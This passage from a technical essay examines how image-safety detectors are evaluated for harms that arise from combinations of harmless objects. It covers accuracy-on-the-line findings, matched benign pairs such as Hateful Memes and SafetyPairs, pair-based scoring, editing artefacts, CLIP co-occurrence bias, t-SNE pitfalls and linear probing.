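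The same problem affects a broader claim in the second version of the paper, that the rating study shows MCCU-ViT can replace human annotators in large evaluations. When image generators are compared on thousands of pictures, random errors on single pictures largely cancel out, so a low correlation across pictures would not necessarily make the comparison wrong. But systematic errors, such as flagging the harmless arrangements that a safer generator produces, would remain. A better check would be to have people rate a sample of pictures from each of the ten generators, then compare the ranking of generators from those ratings with the detector's ranking.

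### Accuracy on the line

Researchers who study distribution shift often report another kind of correlation, which is easy to confuse with this one. In the rating study, each point is a picture, and a single detector scores all the pictures. In research on "accuracy on the line", each point is a model, with its accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on unfamiliar data on the vertical axis.

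In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the original kind of data against its accuracy on new data, the points often lay almost exactly on a line. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation when the new data came from a later reproduction of the standard ImageNet test, and 98.4% when it was satellite photographs from later years. The fit was looser for photographs from new wildlife cameras, at 88% for models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% for models trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line.

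A strong line doesn't mean that models do equally well on both tests. The line is usually below the diagonal, and it is straight only after a transformation called the probit, Φ⁻¹, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which each of two classes of data forms a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the clouds' original centres by α and their width σ by γ, and also moves the centres by an amount β in a random direction. If a linear classifier has accuracy A on the old data and A′ on the new, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

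|Φ⁻¹(A′) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(A)| ≤ (β ÷ γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ d).

The right-hand side shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, which leaves a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a model that is 90% accurate on familiar data would be about 82% accurate on the new data, and one that is 99% accurate would drop to about 95%.

If 50 detectors' scores on familiar and held-out pairs fell close to a rising line, a tester could predict a similar new detector's held-out score from its familiar score, and would have good reason to choose the detector with the best familiar score. The prediction would be valid only for the same kind of held-out material.

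The pattern also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Their theory holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to how the classifiers work. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the relation can be far from linear. A test with safe pictures of both objects is similar, because the tester picks the pictures to defeat a rule that the detectors probably share.

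Several later papers found that shortcuts can bend or reverse the line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the points form a moon shape when the data contain a misleading correlation. This also undermines a method that uses how often models agree with one another to estimate their accuracy on new, unlabelled data. In those experiments, the models agreed more often than they were correct, as expected if they made the same mistakes. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found cases in which models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data, so choosing a model by its score on familiar data would have missed those that did best on unfamiliar data.

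Labelling errors can contribute to such a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used pictures of digits whose colour partly predicted the label. When some training labels were wrong and the models trained until they fitted all of them, models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on data where colour was less informative. With correct labels, or when training stopped earlier, accuracy on the two kinds of data rose together, as it usually does. Labels for compositional harm are a matter of judgement and will always contain some errors, so developers who train a detector until it fits every label risk the same reversal.

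A strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data may even be a sign that a benchmark does not test for shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when a new dataset can reliably reveal that a model relies on misleading features, and showed that this correlation should not appear in those cases. Most leading benchmarks have it, which suggests that their new data leave the misleading features largely intact.

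The line can also hide failures within a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of related images that broke the usual pattern. In the groups they found, models with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse. These groups sometimes covered more than half of the unfamiliar test set. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' laboratory, MIT LIDS, gives a medical example. Some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

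The same thing could easily happen with object pairs. Suppose four detectors flag any picture in which they recognise both objects, and differ only in how reliably they recognise each object. The mixed test in the last column contains nine unsafe pictures of new pairs for every safe picture with both objects.

| Recognition rate per object | Recall, familiar pairs | Recall, new pairs | Safe pictures with both objects passed | Accuracy, mixed test |
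|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 64% | 36% | 61% |
| 90% | 81% | 81% | 19% | 75% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% | 98% | 2% | 88% |

The calculation assumes that each detector recognises the two objects independently and equally well in every kind of picture. Under this assumption, recall on familiar pairs, recall on new pairs and accuracy on the mixed test all rank the detectors in the same order. Accuracy on the safe pictures ranks them in the reverse order, and the detector that does best on the other tests labels only 2% of the family dinners as safe.

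Nobody has published enough results on pair-disjoint splits to show whether safety detectors' scores on random and pair-disjoint splits follow a line. MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision swapped ranks between the two splits, but two detectors can't establish a pattern, and they differed by less than two points on new pairs. A tester with more detectors should plot accuracy separately for unsafe and safe pictures of the same new pairs, because a single plot of overall accuracy could look like the last column of the table.

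## Testing with matched examples that differ only in what makes them unsafe

A safe picture containing both objects, such as a child and a bottle of wine at a family dinner, can expose a detector that has only memorised object pairs. Two pictures that differ only in what makes one of them unsafe give a tighter comparison. Suppose both show the same child, parents, table and bottle, but the child is drinking the wine in only one. A rule that depends only on which objects are present must label both pictures the same way, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores exactly 50% on such pairs.

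A matched pair can show different things depending on what the tester changes. The table starts from a picture of a child drinking wine and lists four ways to make it safe. It assumes that "milk" is on the detector's list of trained concepts and "adult" is not.

| Change | Shortcuts that would still flag the new picture |
|---|---|
| Remove the bottle | Single concept (child) |
| Replace the wine with milk | Single concept (child), two-concept count |
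| Replace the child with an adult | Single concept (wine bottle) |
| Give the wine to the parents | Pair memorisation, single concept (either), two-concept count, probably theme |

Only giving the wine to the parents tests for pair memorisation, because each of the other changes removes one of the two concepts.

### Benign confounders in hateful memes

Matched examples were first used in this field with memes, which combine a picture with a short text. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 10,000 memes, built at Facebook, in which many of the hateful memes have harmless near-copies. The paper calls these copies benign confounders and defines one as "a minimum replacement image or replacement text that flips the label".

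Their example is the sentence "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a picture of a skunk but a compliment over a picture of roses. A detector that uses only the text can't distinguish the two. The same skunk picture becomes harmless if the text merely says that skunks have a particular smell, and a detector that uses only the picture can't distinguish this version from the insult.

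The search for confounders also helped sort the memes. If annotators could find no text that made a picture harmless, they concluded that the picture was hateful by itself.

Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Detectors that used only the picture were right about 52% to 53% of the time, and one that used only the text was right 62.8% of the time. The best detector that used both was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 84.7% for trained annotators.

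The confounders don't guarantee that a detector needs the "sophisticated multimodal reasoning" that Kiela and colleagues designed the set to require. A detector that adds up points could label all three memes correctly if it gave points only to the skunk and the sentence about smell, and needed both to reach its threshold. Adding points would fail only if the two replacements were also hateful together, and roses with a fact about skunks are not. The confounders therefore rule out reliance on the text or the picture alone, much as swapping the wine for milk and the child for an adult rules out single-concept rules, but they don't rule out memorising the combination.

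On these memes, a detector that simply averaged the scores of a picture-only model and a text-only model was right 63.2% of the time, hardly better than the text-only model alone.

### When the matching gives away the answer

Matched sets can also create their own shortcut. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) describes an entry to Facebook's competition that inferred labels from the structure of the dataset. Zhong searched for groups of three memes in which the first shared its picture with the second and its text with the third. The first was almost always hateful, because the other two were its confounders.

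This rule was right about 98% of the time on such groups in the development data, without using any information about what the memes meant. The groups made up about 40% of the development and test sets. Zhong used the rule to label the groups in the test set, then added them to the training data. With a similar rule for groups of two, the final system reached 86.8% accuracy, above the annotators' score on the original test set. Zhong acknowledges that the rules may have little practical use outside the dataset.

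A tester can block this shortcut by giving the detector one item at a time and keeping all test items, even unlabelled ones, away from the detector's developers. The tester can also add decoys, such as two near-identical pictures that are both safe, so that the label can't be inferred from having a twin.

### Which part of a meme the detectors used

Later studies tried to measure whether meme detectors rely more on the picture or the text, and reached opposite conclusions. Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, calculated how sensitive a detector's output was to each part of its input, then added up the results separately for the picture and the text. The picture had the larger total in all four detectors they tested. However, each picture contributed 100 regions to its total, while the text averaged 14 words, which Hee and colleagues suggest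 might explain the result.

In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) divided each picture into about as many patches as the text had words, then hid different combinations of patches and words and recorded how the output changed. By this measure, the text contributed 83% on average. They used a different detector from those in the earlier study, so both results could be correct.

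Changing the input and checking the verdict avoids the problem of how to divide credit. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with 100 memes about famous people, replacing either the text or the person in the picture. A detector trained on Facebook's memes had an F1 of 0.75 when the text changed but only 0.43 when the picture changed. It usually kept its verdict when the picture changed, even if the new picture made the meme harmless.

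A detector that uses both a meme's image and its text can still memorise pairs, with a word in place of one of the objects. Hee and colleagues found that one detector wrongly flagged as hateful a meme with a picture of a woman and text about ordering a dishwasher. "Dishwasher" is sometimes a sexist insult, and they infer that the detector had learned to treat the word as hateful whenever it appeared with a picture of a woman.

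The two parts are also harder to separate than they seem, because a meme's text is usually printed on the picture. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that a CLIP detector given only the picture did much better than one given only the text, and suggests that CLIP was reading the words in the image. Tests of image detectors that use pictures with signs, labels or captions should therefore keep the words the same in both members of a pair. Otherwise, the detector could be responding to the word "wine" on a label.

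*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that newer vision-language models still overlook context and react too strongly to keywords in memes, and that they sometimes give the right label for the wrong reason.

### Harm that needs both the image and the text

Some detectors judge an image together with a user's message. VLSU, a benchmark by Palaskar and colleagues, tests such pairs. One harmful pair is a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Annotators rated the image alone, the text alone and then the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material mentions a harm without promoting it, such as a history lesson about violence. Of the 27 possible patterns of ratings, 17 occurred.

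These separate ratings let a tester pick out the harmful combinations whose parts are both safe. The five models with published results for each pattern classified only 20% to 55% of these combinations correctly. Random guessing among the three labels would be correct a third of the time.

The models also made the opposite error, often rating a safe or borderline combination too severely because one part of it was unsafe. Together, the two errors suggest that the models judged the parts separately and did little to combine them. The text seems to have had more influence, since Palaskar and colleagues found that verdicts on the combination agreed more with verdicts on the text alone than on the image alone.

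Newer models did better overall, but not as well as people. In a simpler two-label test, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the highest F1 of the 17 models at 74.6%, while human annotators reached 91.0%. Both models now have successors.

VLSU uses each image only once, so it contains no matched pairs. A tester could create such pairs by giving each image two messages, one that makes the combination harmful and one that leaves it harmless.

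Matched texts are also useful because a model can learn to associate incidental words with refusal. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. In the training data, some incidental words appeared mostly in questions the model was supposed to refuse, and others mostly in questions it was supposed to answer. Refusals then depended partly on those words, so the models refused some harmless questions and their apparent safety was unreliable.

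A tester can check for this by rewording a question without changing its meaning and seeing whether the verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues also tried machine unlearning, which removes harmful knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. This reduced needless refusals by up to 84%.

### How SafetyPairs turns an unsafe image into a safe one

Image-editing models can make much smaller changes than replacing a meme's entire picture. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) used one of these models to build 1,510 matched pairs of images. It started with unsafe images from the LlavaGuard dataset, which includes written policies and explanations of why each image breaks them.

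For each image, a vision-language model first wrote a caption that included anything the policy covered. GPT-4o used the caption, the policy and the explanation to write a short instruction for removing the unsafe feature and leaving the rest alone. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, carried out the instruction four times from different random starting points. If none of the results was good enough, the process could restart with a new instruction, up to three times in all.

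Editing models often change the wrong thing, so the process included an automatic check. GPT-4o wrote about five yes-or-no questions for each edit, some about what should have changed and others about what should have stayed the same. For a picture of a child drinking wine, suitable questions might be "Is the child holding a bottle?" and "Is there a lamp on the table?" GPT-4o then answered the questions from the edited image, and one wrong answer was enough to reject the edit. Helbling and colleagues kept the questions concrete because they expected models to be poor at judging whether an image is safe.

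The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then looked at the edits that passed and rejected 23% of them, leaving about 22% of all edits (0.28 × 0.77).

Helbling and colleagues edited unsafe images into safe ones, never the reverse. They explain that this direction gave more realistic results because an unsafe image usually has one thing that makes it unsafe. It also avoids creating new harmful images.

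Many of the pairs are easier than the two pictures of the family with the wine. The instructions favour changes to concrete objects, and the researchers' examples of unsafe features are blood and weapons. If the edit removes a gun, a detector can get both pictures right by recognising guns. SafetyPairs therefore mostly tests whether a detector can detect the unsafe feature, rather than whether it can recognise how two harmless objects are related.

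### What the models missed

Helbling and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on SafetyPairs and on ordinary LlavaGuard images, about half of them safe. They gave each model one image at a time, with the policy. The accuracy figures in the table are published, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe images. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for ordinary images and the second for SafetyPairs.

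| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.3%, 73.0% | 70%, 64% | 19%, 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 72.9%, 69.9% | 67%, 62% | 22%, 22% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 70.9%, 67.0% | 55%, 47% | 14%, 13% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1%, 63.1% | 46%, 39% | 10%, 13% |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 67.9%, 64.3% | 47%, 37% | 11%, 9% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.3%, 67.1% | 51%, 44% | 17%, 9% |
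| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 66.9%, 63.2% | 45%, 37% | 11%, 11% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 62.5%, 57.9% | 32%, 21% | 7%, 5% |

All eight models were less accurate on SafetyPairs. The average drop was 3.3 points for accuracy and 4.3 for F1, though Helbling and colleagues describe it as about five points.

The last two columns of the table suggest that the drop came, unexpectedly, from which unsafe images remained in the set. On average, the models flagged eight points fewer of the unsafe images, while their false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 14% to 12%. Only the safe images in SafetyPairs are edited, and for most models these were no harder than ordinary safe images. The unsafe images are unchanged from LlavaGuard, and a model that sees one image at a time can't be affected by the edited version when it classifies the original.

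The editing process probably selected images with small unsafe features, which are easier to remove and also easier to miss. The mix of harm categories may have changed too. Helbling and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5 made more errors on pairs that its image encoder represented as more similar. Small unsafe features would also produce that result.

The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models are poor at telling near-identical images apart. Comparing a model's classifications of the two images in each pair would provide better evidence.

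### Scoring by pair

A pair can have four outcomes. The detector may get both members right, flag both, pass both, or reverse them by passing the unsafe picture and flagging the safe one. Average accuracy gives half credit whenever both members get the same verdict, even though the detector hasn't distinguished them at all. The pair score counts only the pairs in which both verdicts are right. The two measures are related by

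pair score = 2 × accuracy − 1 + share of pairs reversed.

The table shows how different the outcomes can be for the same accuracy. Detectors A, B and C are invented.

| | Both right | Same verdict for both | Reversed | Accuracy | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 70% | 40% |
| Detector B | 49 | 42 | 9 | 70% | 49% |
| Detector C | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Coin toss for each picture (expected) | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% |
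| Any rule based only on objects, when both pictures have the same objects | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

A coin toss and an object-based rule have the same accuracy, but only the coin toss ever classifies both examples in a matched pair correctly. The pair score is therefore much better than accuracy for identifying a detector that has memorised object pairs.

Helbling and colleagues sort the errors into these types but do not tabulate the pair scores. The formula gives a minimum for each model, and the share of unsafe images flagged gives a maximum. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63%, but it must have got both pictures right in 26% to 39% of pairs. For Gemma 3 (4B), the best model in the test, the range is 46% to 64%. The most common error by far was to pass both pictures as safe. Reversals were the rarest, so the true scores are probably in the lower part of each range.

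A low pair score can also come from a badly chosen threshold. InternVL3 (14B) got at most 21% of the pairs right, which is worse than random guessing, because it flagged so few images. Suppose a detector flags images that score above 0.5. It gives the unsafe and safe images in one pair scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and those in another pair 0.4 and 0.2. It flags both images in the first pair and neither in the second, so its pair score is zero even though it scored the unsafe image higher in both pairs.

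For detectors that output scores, the tester should therefore also report how often the unsafe member of a pair scores higher than the safe one. With a detector that can't tell the two apart, this would happen about half the time. The usual threshold-free measure, the area under the ROC curve, compares unsafe images with safe images in general. It can be high even if the detector never distinguishes the members of a pair, as long as it separates most unsafe scenes from unrelated safe ones.

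Pair scores are most informative on concept pairs held out of training. If both images in a matched pair show the same two objects, only a detector that responds to the relation between the objects, or to something closely linked to it, will reliably classify both images correctly.

### Training on edited counterparts

Edited images can also help train a detector. Helbling and colleagues trained linear probes, which are single-layer classifiers, on the output of four image encoders, including CLIP. Each probe learned one category of harm from 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited safe versions of the unsafe images to the training set improved F1 and the area under the ROC curve on ordinary LlavaGuard images held out of training. They plot these gains but do not state their size.

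A simple probe shows why this could work. Suppose it scores images along the line between the average encoding of the unsafe images and the average encoding of the safe ones. With a few unrelated images, that line partly reflects accidents, such as more of the unsafe pictures having been taken at night. With edited pairs, the background is almost the same on both sides and mostly cancels out. If σ² is the variance of one feature within each class, n is the number of images per class and ρ is the correlation between the two members of a pair, the variance of the difference between the averages is

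2σ² ÷ n for unrelated images and 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ n for matched pairs.

With a correlation of 0.9, eight pairs would locate the difference as precisely as 80 unrelated images per class.

Some of the gain may come from more data. Adding an edited, safe version of each unsafe image turns 32 images per class into 32 unsafe and 64 safe ones. A fair control would add 32 ordinary safe images instead. The method may still be worthwhile for developers, because unsafe images with explanations are hard to collect and the method reuses the ones they already have.

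The same approach could supply the matched safe images that TwoHamsters lacks. If a developer edited each picture of a child drinking wine so that the parents held the bottle instead, and labelled the result "safe", no rule based only on objects could fit the training data. The detector would have to use something else, such as who is holding the bottle. Nobody has tested whether a detector trained this way would do the same for concept pairs that were not in its training data.

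The closest evidence comes from SpuriVerse, Yang and colleagues' collection of 124 misleading correlations, which covers general questions about images rather than safety. For each correlation, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the question and correct answer the same. For example, a question might be about the weather on a sunny day, with an umbrella in only some of the images. This differs from SafetyPairs, which changes the feature that should alter the verdict. Yang and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models on the 124 original images, and none beat random guessing. The best model was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 40.7% for guessing.

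They then fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. In the table, "misleading" means original images with correlations that were not in the training set.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 (11B), misleading | Llama 3.2 (11B), ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL (7B), misleading | Qwen2.5-VL (7B), ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 73% | 35% | 81% |
| Ordinary images | 49% | 71% | 34% | 80% |
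| Synthetic misleading images | 80% | 57% | 78% | 67% |
| A mixture of both | 71% | 65% | 65% | 74% |

Training on misleading images roughly doubled accuracy on new kinds of misleading feature, but training on ordinary images did not. This suggests that a model can learn to avoid shortcuts in general, although each test used only about 25 correlations.

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common misleading images are. If a share p of the questions is misleading, fine-tuning raises overall accuracy only when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which requires p to be above 30% for Llama and 24% for Qwen. With the mixture, these break-even points fall to 23% and 18%.

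The loss may partly come from a new shortcut. In the synthetic training images, the prominent feature always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could have learned to avoid whatever answer that feature suggested. A safety detector might similarly learn that a bottle on a table with adults means "safe", and then miss a child drinking at that table. Training on both images in each pair makes this less likely.

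### Editing traces and other limits

Image-editing models can leave traces, such as slightly smoother textures or small changes in colour, that people don't notice but a classifier may detect. In SafetyPairs, every safe image has been through the editing model and no unsafe image has. A classifier trained on these pairs could label every image correctly by recognising which ones were edited. More pairs would not help, because the two images in each pair share a background but only the safe one has the trace.

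Nobody has published a measurement of how much detectors rely on editing traces in SafetyPairs. These traces can't explain the probes' success, because Helbling and colleagues tested the probes on unedited images. They are also unlikely to have helped the eight vision-language models much, since those models had not trained on the pairs. The risk is greatest for a detector that is both trained and tested on edited pairs.

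A tester can check for this by also making an irrelevant edit to the unsafe picture, such as changing the colour of the curtains. The table compares a detector that responds to the harmful relation with one that marks any edited image as safe.

| Picture | Edited | Harmful relation | Editing trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child drinks wine | No | flag | flag |
| Child drinks wine, curtains recoloured | Yes | flag | pass |
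| Wine moved from the child to the parents | Yes | pass | pass |
| Ordinary photograph of a family dinner | No | pass | flag |

SafetyPairs has only the first and third kinds of picture, and the two detectors give the same answers on both. Recolouring the curtains in the unsafe picture makes their answers differ without creating a new harmful scene. The tester should use the same editing model and change an area of similar size, because a larger edit may leave a stronger trace.

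Edits can also change more than the tester intended. An edit that removes a bottle might also change the child's expression or apparent age, and about five questions can't cover everything in a picture. GPT-4o wrote the questions, answered them and was also one of the models in the test, so the things it tends to miss may have affected which pairs remained. The tester could ask people who don't know the purpose of the edit to list every difference they see between the two pictures, then discard pairs that also differ in ways that don't matter to the policy.

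Rearranging objects is probably harder for an editing model than removing one, and most edits failed even in SafetyPairs. For a few important concept pairs, staging the photographs may be easier. The same actors could sit at the same table with the same bottle of grape juice labelled as wine, with the bottle in front of the parents in one photograph and in the child's hands in the other. Neither photograph would contain editing traces, and a tester could repeat the scene with different families, rooms and bottles.

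## Finding where the error arises inside the model

Matched pictures can show that a detector gives the same label to a child drinking wine and a child at a family dinner, but not why. The model may fail to detect the bottle, detect the child and the bottle but not who is drinking, or detect who is drinking but give that too little weight when it assigns the label. These failures need different fixes. A more accurate image encoder, for instance, won't fix the third.

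Researchers tell these failures apart with probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that they train to predict a property of an image from the numbers inside a model, without changing the model.

| Stage that fails | What probes find | The detector's score when the wine moves from the parents to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The child or the bottle is hard to detect | Changes little or unpredictably |
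| Relating | Both objects, but not who has the wine | Doesn't change systematically |
| Deciding | Both objects and who has the wine | Rises, but the verdict stays the same |

### Rare combinations are harder to see

An encoder may fail to recognise an ordinary object because of what appears beside it. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this effect in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. They counted how often two words appear in the same caption to estimate how often the things they name appear in the same image.

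Raw counts would mislead, because two rare words seldom meet even when they belong together. Qu and Xie therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))].

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and negative if they appear together less often.

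Suppose that, in a million captions, "wine" appears in 10,000, "child" in 20,000 and "corkscrew" in 200. By chance, "wine" would appear with "child" in 200 captions and with "corkscrew" in two. If it actually appears with each in 100 captions, the PMI is ln(100 ÷ 200) = −0.7 for "child" and ln(100 ÷ 2) = 3.9 for "corkscrew". Although the counts are equal, "wine" appears with "corkscrew" much more often than expected by chance, and with "child" less often.

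Qu and Xie generated pictures of 200,000 word pairs, each combining an object category from ImageNet with something else, and had CLIP name the category. Accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. Larger CLIP models barely narrowed the gap, from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

The reported correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy must describe averages over groups of pictures, because CLIP is either right or wrong about a single picture. If PMI follows a bell curve, a 14-point gap in accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07 across single pictures. PMI therefore predicts which kinds of pair CLIP gets wrong more often, but it is a weak predictor for any single picture.

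Part of the gap could come from the image generator, which may draw unusual pairs badly. A second experiment instead used real photographs, each with a small picture of another object pasted in, at most a tenth of the photograph's size. Accuracy fell by up to 10% when the pasted object was one that rarely appears in captions with the main object. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs shrank the gap on new ones from 10 points to 1 but hardly helped on the generated pictures, so it did not fix the problem for unusual pairs in general.

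*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that the more objects an image contains, the further its embedding is from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, those labels are about as close to random noise as they are to the image. A wine bottle on a full dinner table may therefore have little effect on the image's embedding.

The effect also appears in vision-language models built on CLIP. LLaVA's accuracy on two sets of questions about images was 15 points lower when the words in the question and answer rarely appeared together in captions. The pattern was similar when LLaVA used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are not public, so other encoders trained on web images may well share it, including MCCU-ViT's, which was trained on a different web collection.

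Co-occurrence can also push answers towards "yes". On questions whose correct answer was "yes", LLaVA answered correctly more often when the words in the question had a high PMI. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of what the image shows. Questions whose correct answer is "no" would test this interpretation better, because a model that simply recognises familiar pairs more reliably would also answer "yes" more often when "yes" is correct.

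A detector could miss a held-out pair such as "mosque and pig" because its encoder recognises the pig less well beside a mosque, even if its head has learned something general about harm. A tester can check for this by seeing whether probes find both objects in the pictures the detector missed. MCCU-ViT's two concept heads already work as such probes. TwoHamsters probably understates these errors, because its CLIP filter removed pictures whose concepts CLIP could not clearly recognise.

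### Harmful pairs on a map of CLIP's numbers

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that CLIP represents the harm in TwoHamsters pictures. They computed CLIP embeddings for pictures of harmful pairs and of the single concepts, then plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE. The first version of their paper reports that the harmful pictures consistently lie between the clusters for the two harmless concepts they combine. The second version more cautiously describes them as near or between those clusters, with no clearly separate unsafe cluster.

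Zhang and colleagues also compared the pictures with texts and found that the harmful ones were closer to descriptions of their contents than to texts naming the harm. They conclude that the unsafe meaning comes from the relation between the concepts and from social context, and that this helps explain why filters miss it.

A position between two clusters is not specific to harm, however. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found the same arrangement in harmless scenes of coloured shapes and animals. CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is roughly a sum,

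embedding of scene ≈ u₁ + u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are vectors for the two objects. Such sums accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation between image embeddings. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's even produced an embedding that probes usually read as the edited scene.

If the model simply adds the vectors for two objects, pictures of the pair will fall between the two single-object clusters. Suppose the vectors for a child and a wine bottle have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5 (an angle of 60°). Their sum lies 30° from each, with a similarity of 0.87. Any picture of a child and a bottle would then be closer to both single-object clusters than those clusters are to each other, whether the child drinks the wine or ignores it. Zhang and colleagues would have needed to include safe pictures of the same pairs to learn anything about harm from the map.

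The t-SNE map also needs careful interpretation. For each pair of points, t-SNE calculates how likely they are to be neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points on the page to match those likelihoods as closely as it can. If the original data form compact, well-separated clusters, the plot will usually show them. But clusters in the plot don't reliably indicate well-separated data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that strongly and very weakly separated data can produce exactly the same plot.

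t-SNE's result doesn't change if every squared distance grows by the same amount. If the points in two clusters are 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart across clusters, the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 96 to both gives 97 and 100, or distances of 9.85 and 10. Points in different clusters are now barely farther apart than points in the same cluster, but the plot is the same.

Bergam and colleagues also show that adding a single point can make clearly clustered data appear as a shapeless blob, and that t-SNE can't depict extreme outliers. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) proves that for some data, no arrangement on the page gets the mismatch below a fixed amount, however many points there are. A plot without a separate unsafe cluster is therefore weak evidence that CLIP's embeddings lack one.

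A tester can skip the plot and measure the position directly. If m₁ and m₂ are the average embeddings of the child pictures and the bottle pictures, a pair picture with embedding z lies at

t = (z − m₁) · (m₂ − m₁) ÷ |m₂ − m₁|²

along the line between them, with t = 0.5 halfway. If safe and unsafe pictures of the pair have the same t, this line doesn't separate them. CLIP embeddings have hundreds of other directions in which they may still differ, and a probe can search all of them at once.

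### Reading a relation with a probe

Testing CLIP by comparing images with texts can also understate how much information it captures. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could match an image, such as one of an orange square and a blue triangle, to the correct caption rather than one with the colours swapped. On three sets of synthetic images, CLIP was right 50% to 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

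Linear probes trained on the image embeddings alone correctly identified the colour or other attribute of a particular object 95% to 99% of the time, even for combinations absent from their training data. The image embeddings therefore encoded which attribute belonged to which object, but comparing them with text embeddings did not reveal this. Similarly, a harmful picture's embedding could encode who is drinking and still be far from the embedding of the text "underage drinking".

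The later study by Uselis and colleagues also found that CLIP joins attributes into objects differently for each combination, which amounts to memorising the combinations. Models they trained from scratch learned a simpler rule and handled new combinations, provided that training covered enough of them. These findings may not apply to safety classifiers, because colour and shape are simpler than an action such as drinking.

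Random guessing among eight possible attributes gives about 12% accuracy, but this is too low a baseline for a probe. A model that represents both colours in a scene without linking them to objects can guess right half the time. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained image encoders to have this deficiency, the probes still scored 66%, so a probe can score well above chance without showing any binding between colours and objects. Because they ran this control, they can treat their 96% result as evidence of binding.

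Other limits apply to any probe. When a model produces more numbers per picture than there are pictures, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, so only its score on new scenes is informative. The probe may also succeed by relying on something that merely accompanies the relation, such as the height of the bottle in the frame. If it fails, the information may be missing or in a form that a linear probe can't extract. A successful probe shows that the information is available to the model, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

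A tester with access to MCCU-ViT could add a fourth head to its frozen encoder and train it on matched pictures to tell who has the wine. If this head worked on pictures of new families and rooms, that information was available to the safety head too. If it failed despite plenty of training pictures, retraining the safety head would probably fail too, and the encoder would need changing.

### The worker and the excavator

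*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested all three stages in one experiment. It concerns construction safety, but the harm has the same form as in the case of a child with wine. A picture of an excavator and a worker shows danger only when the worker is close enough for the machine to hit.

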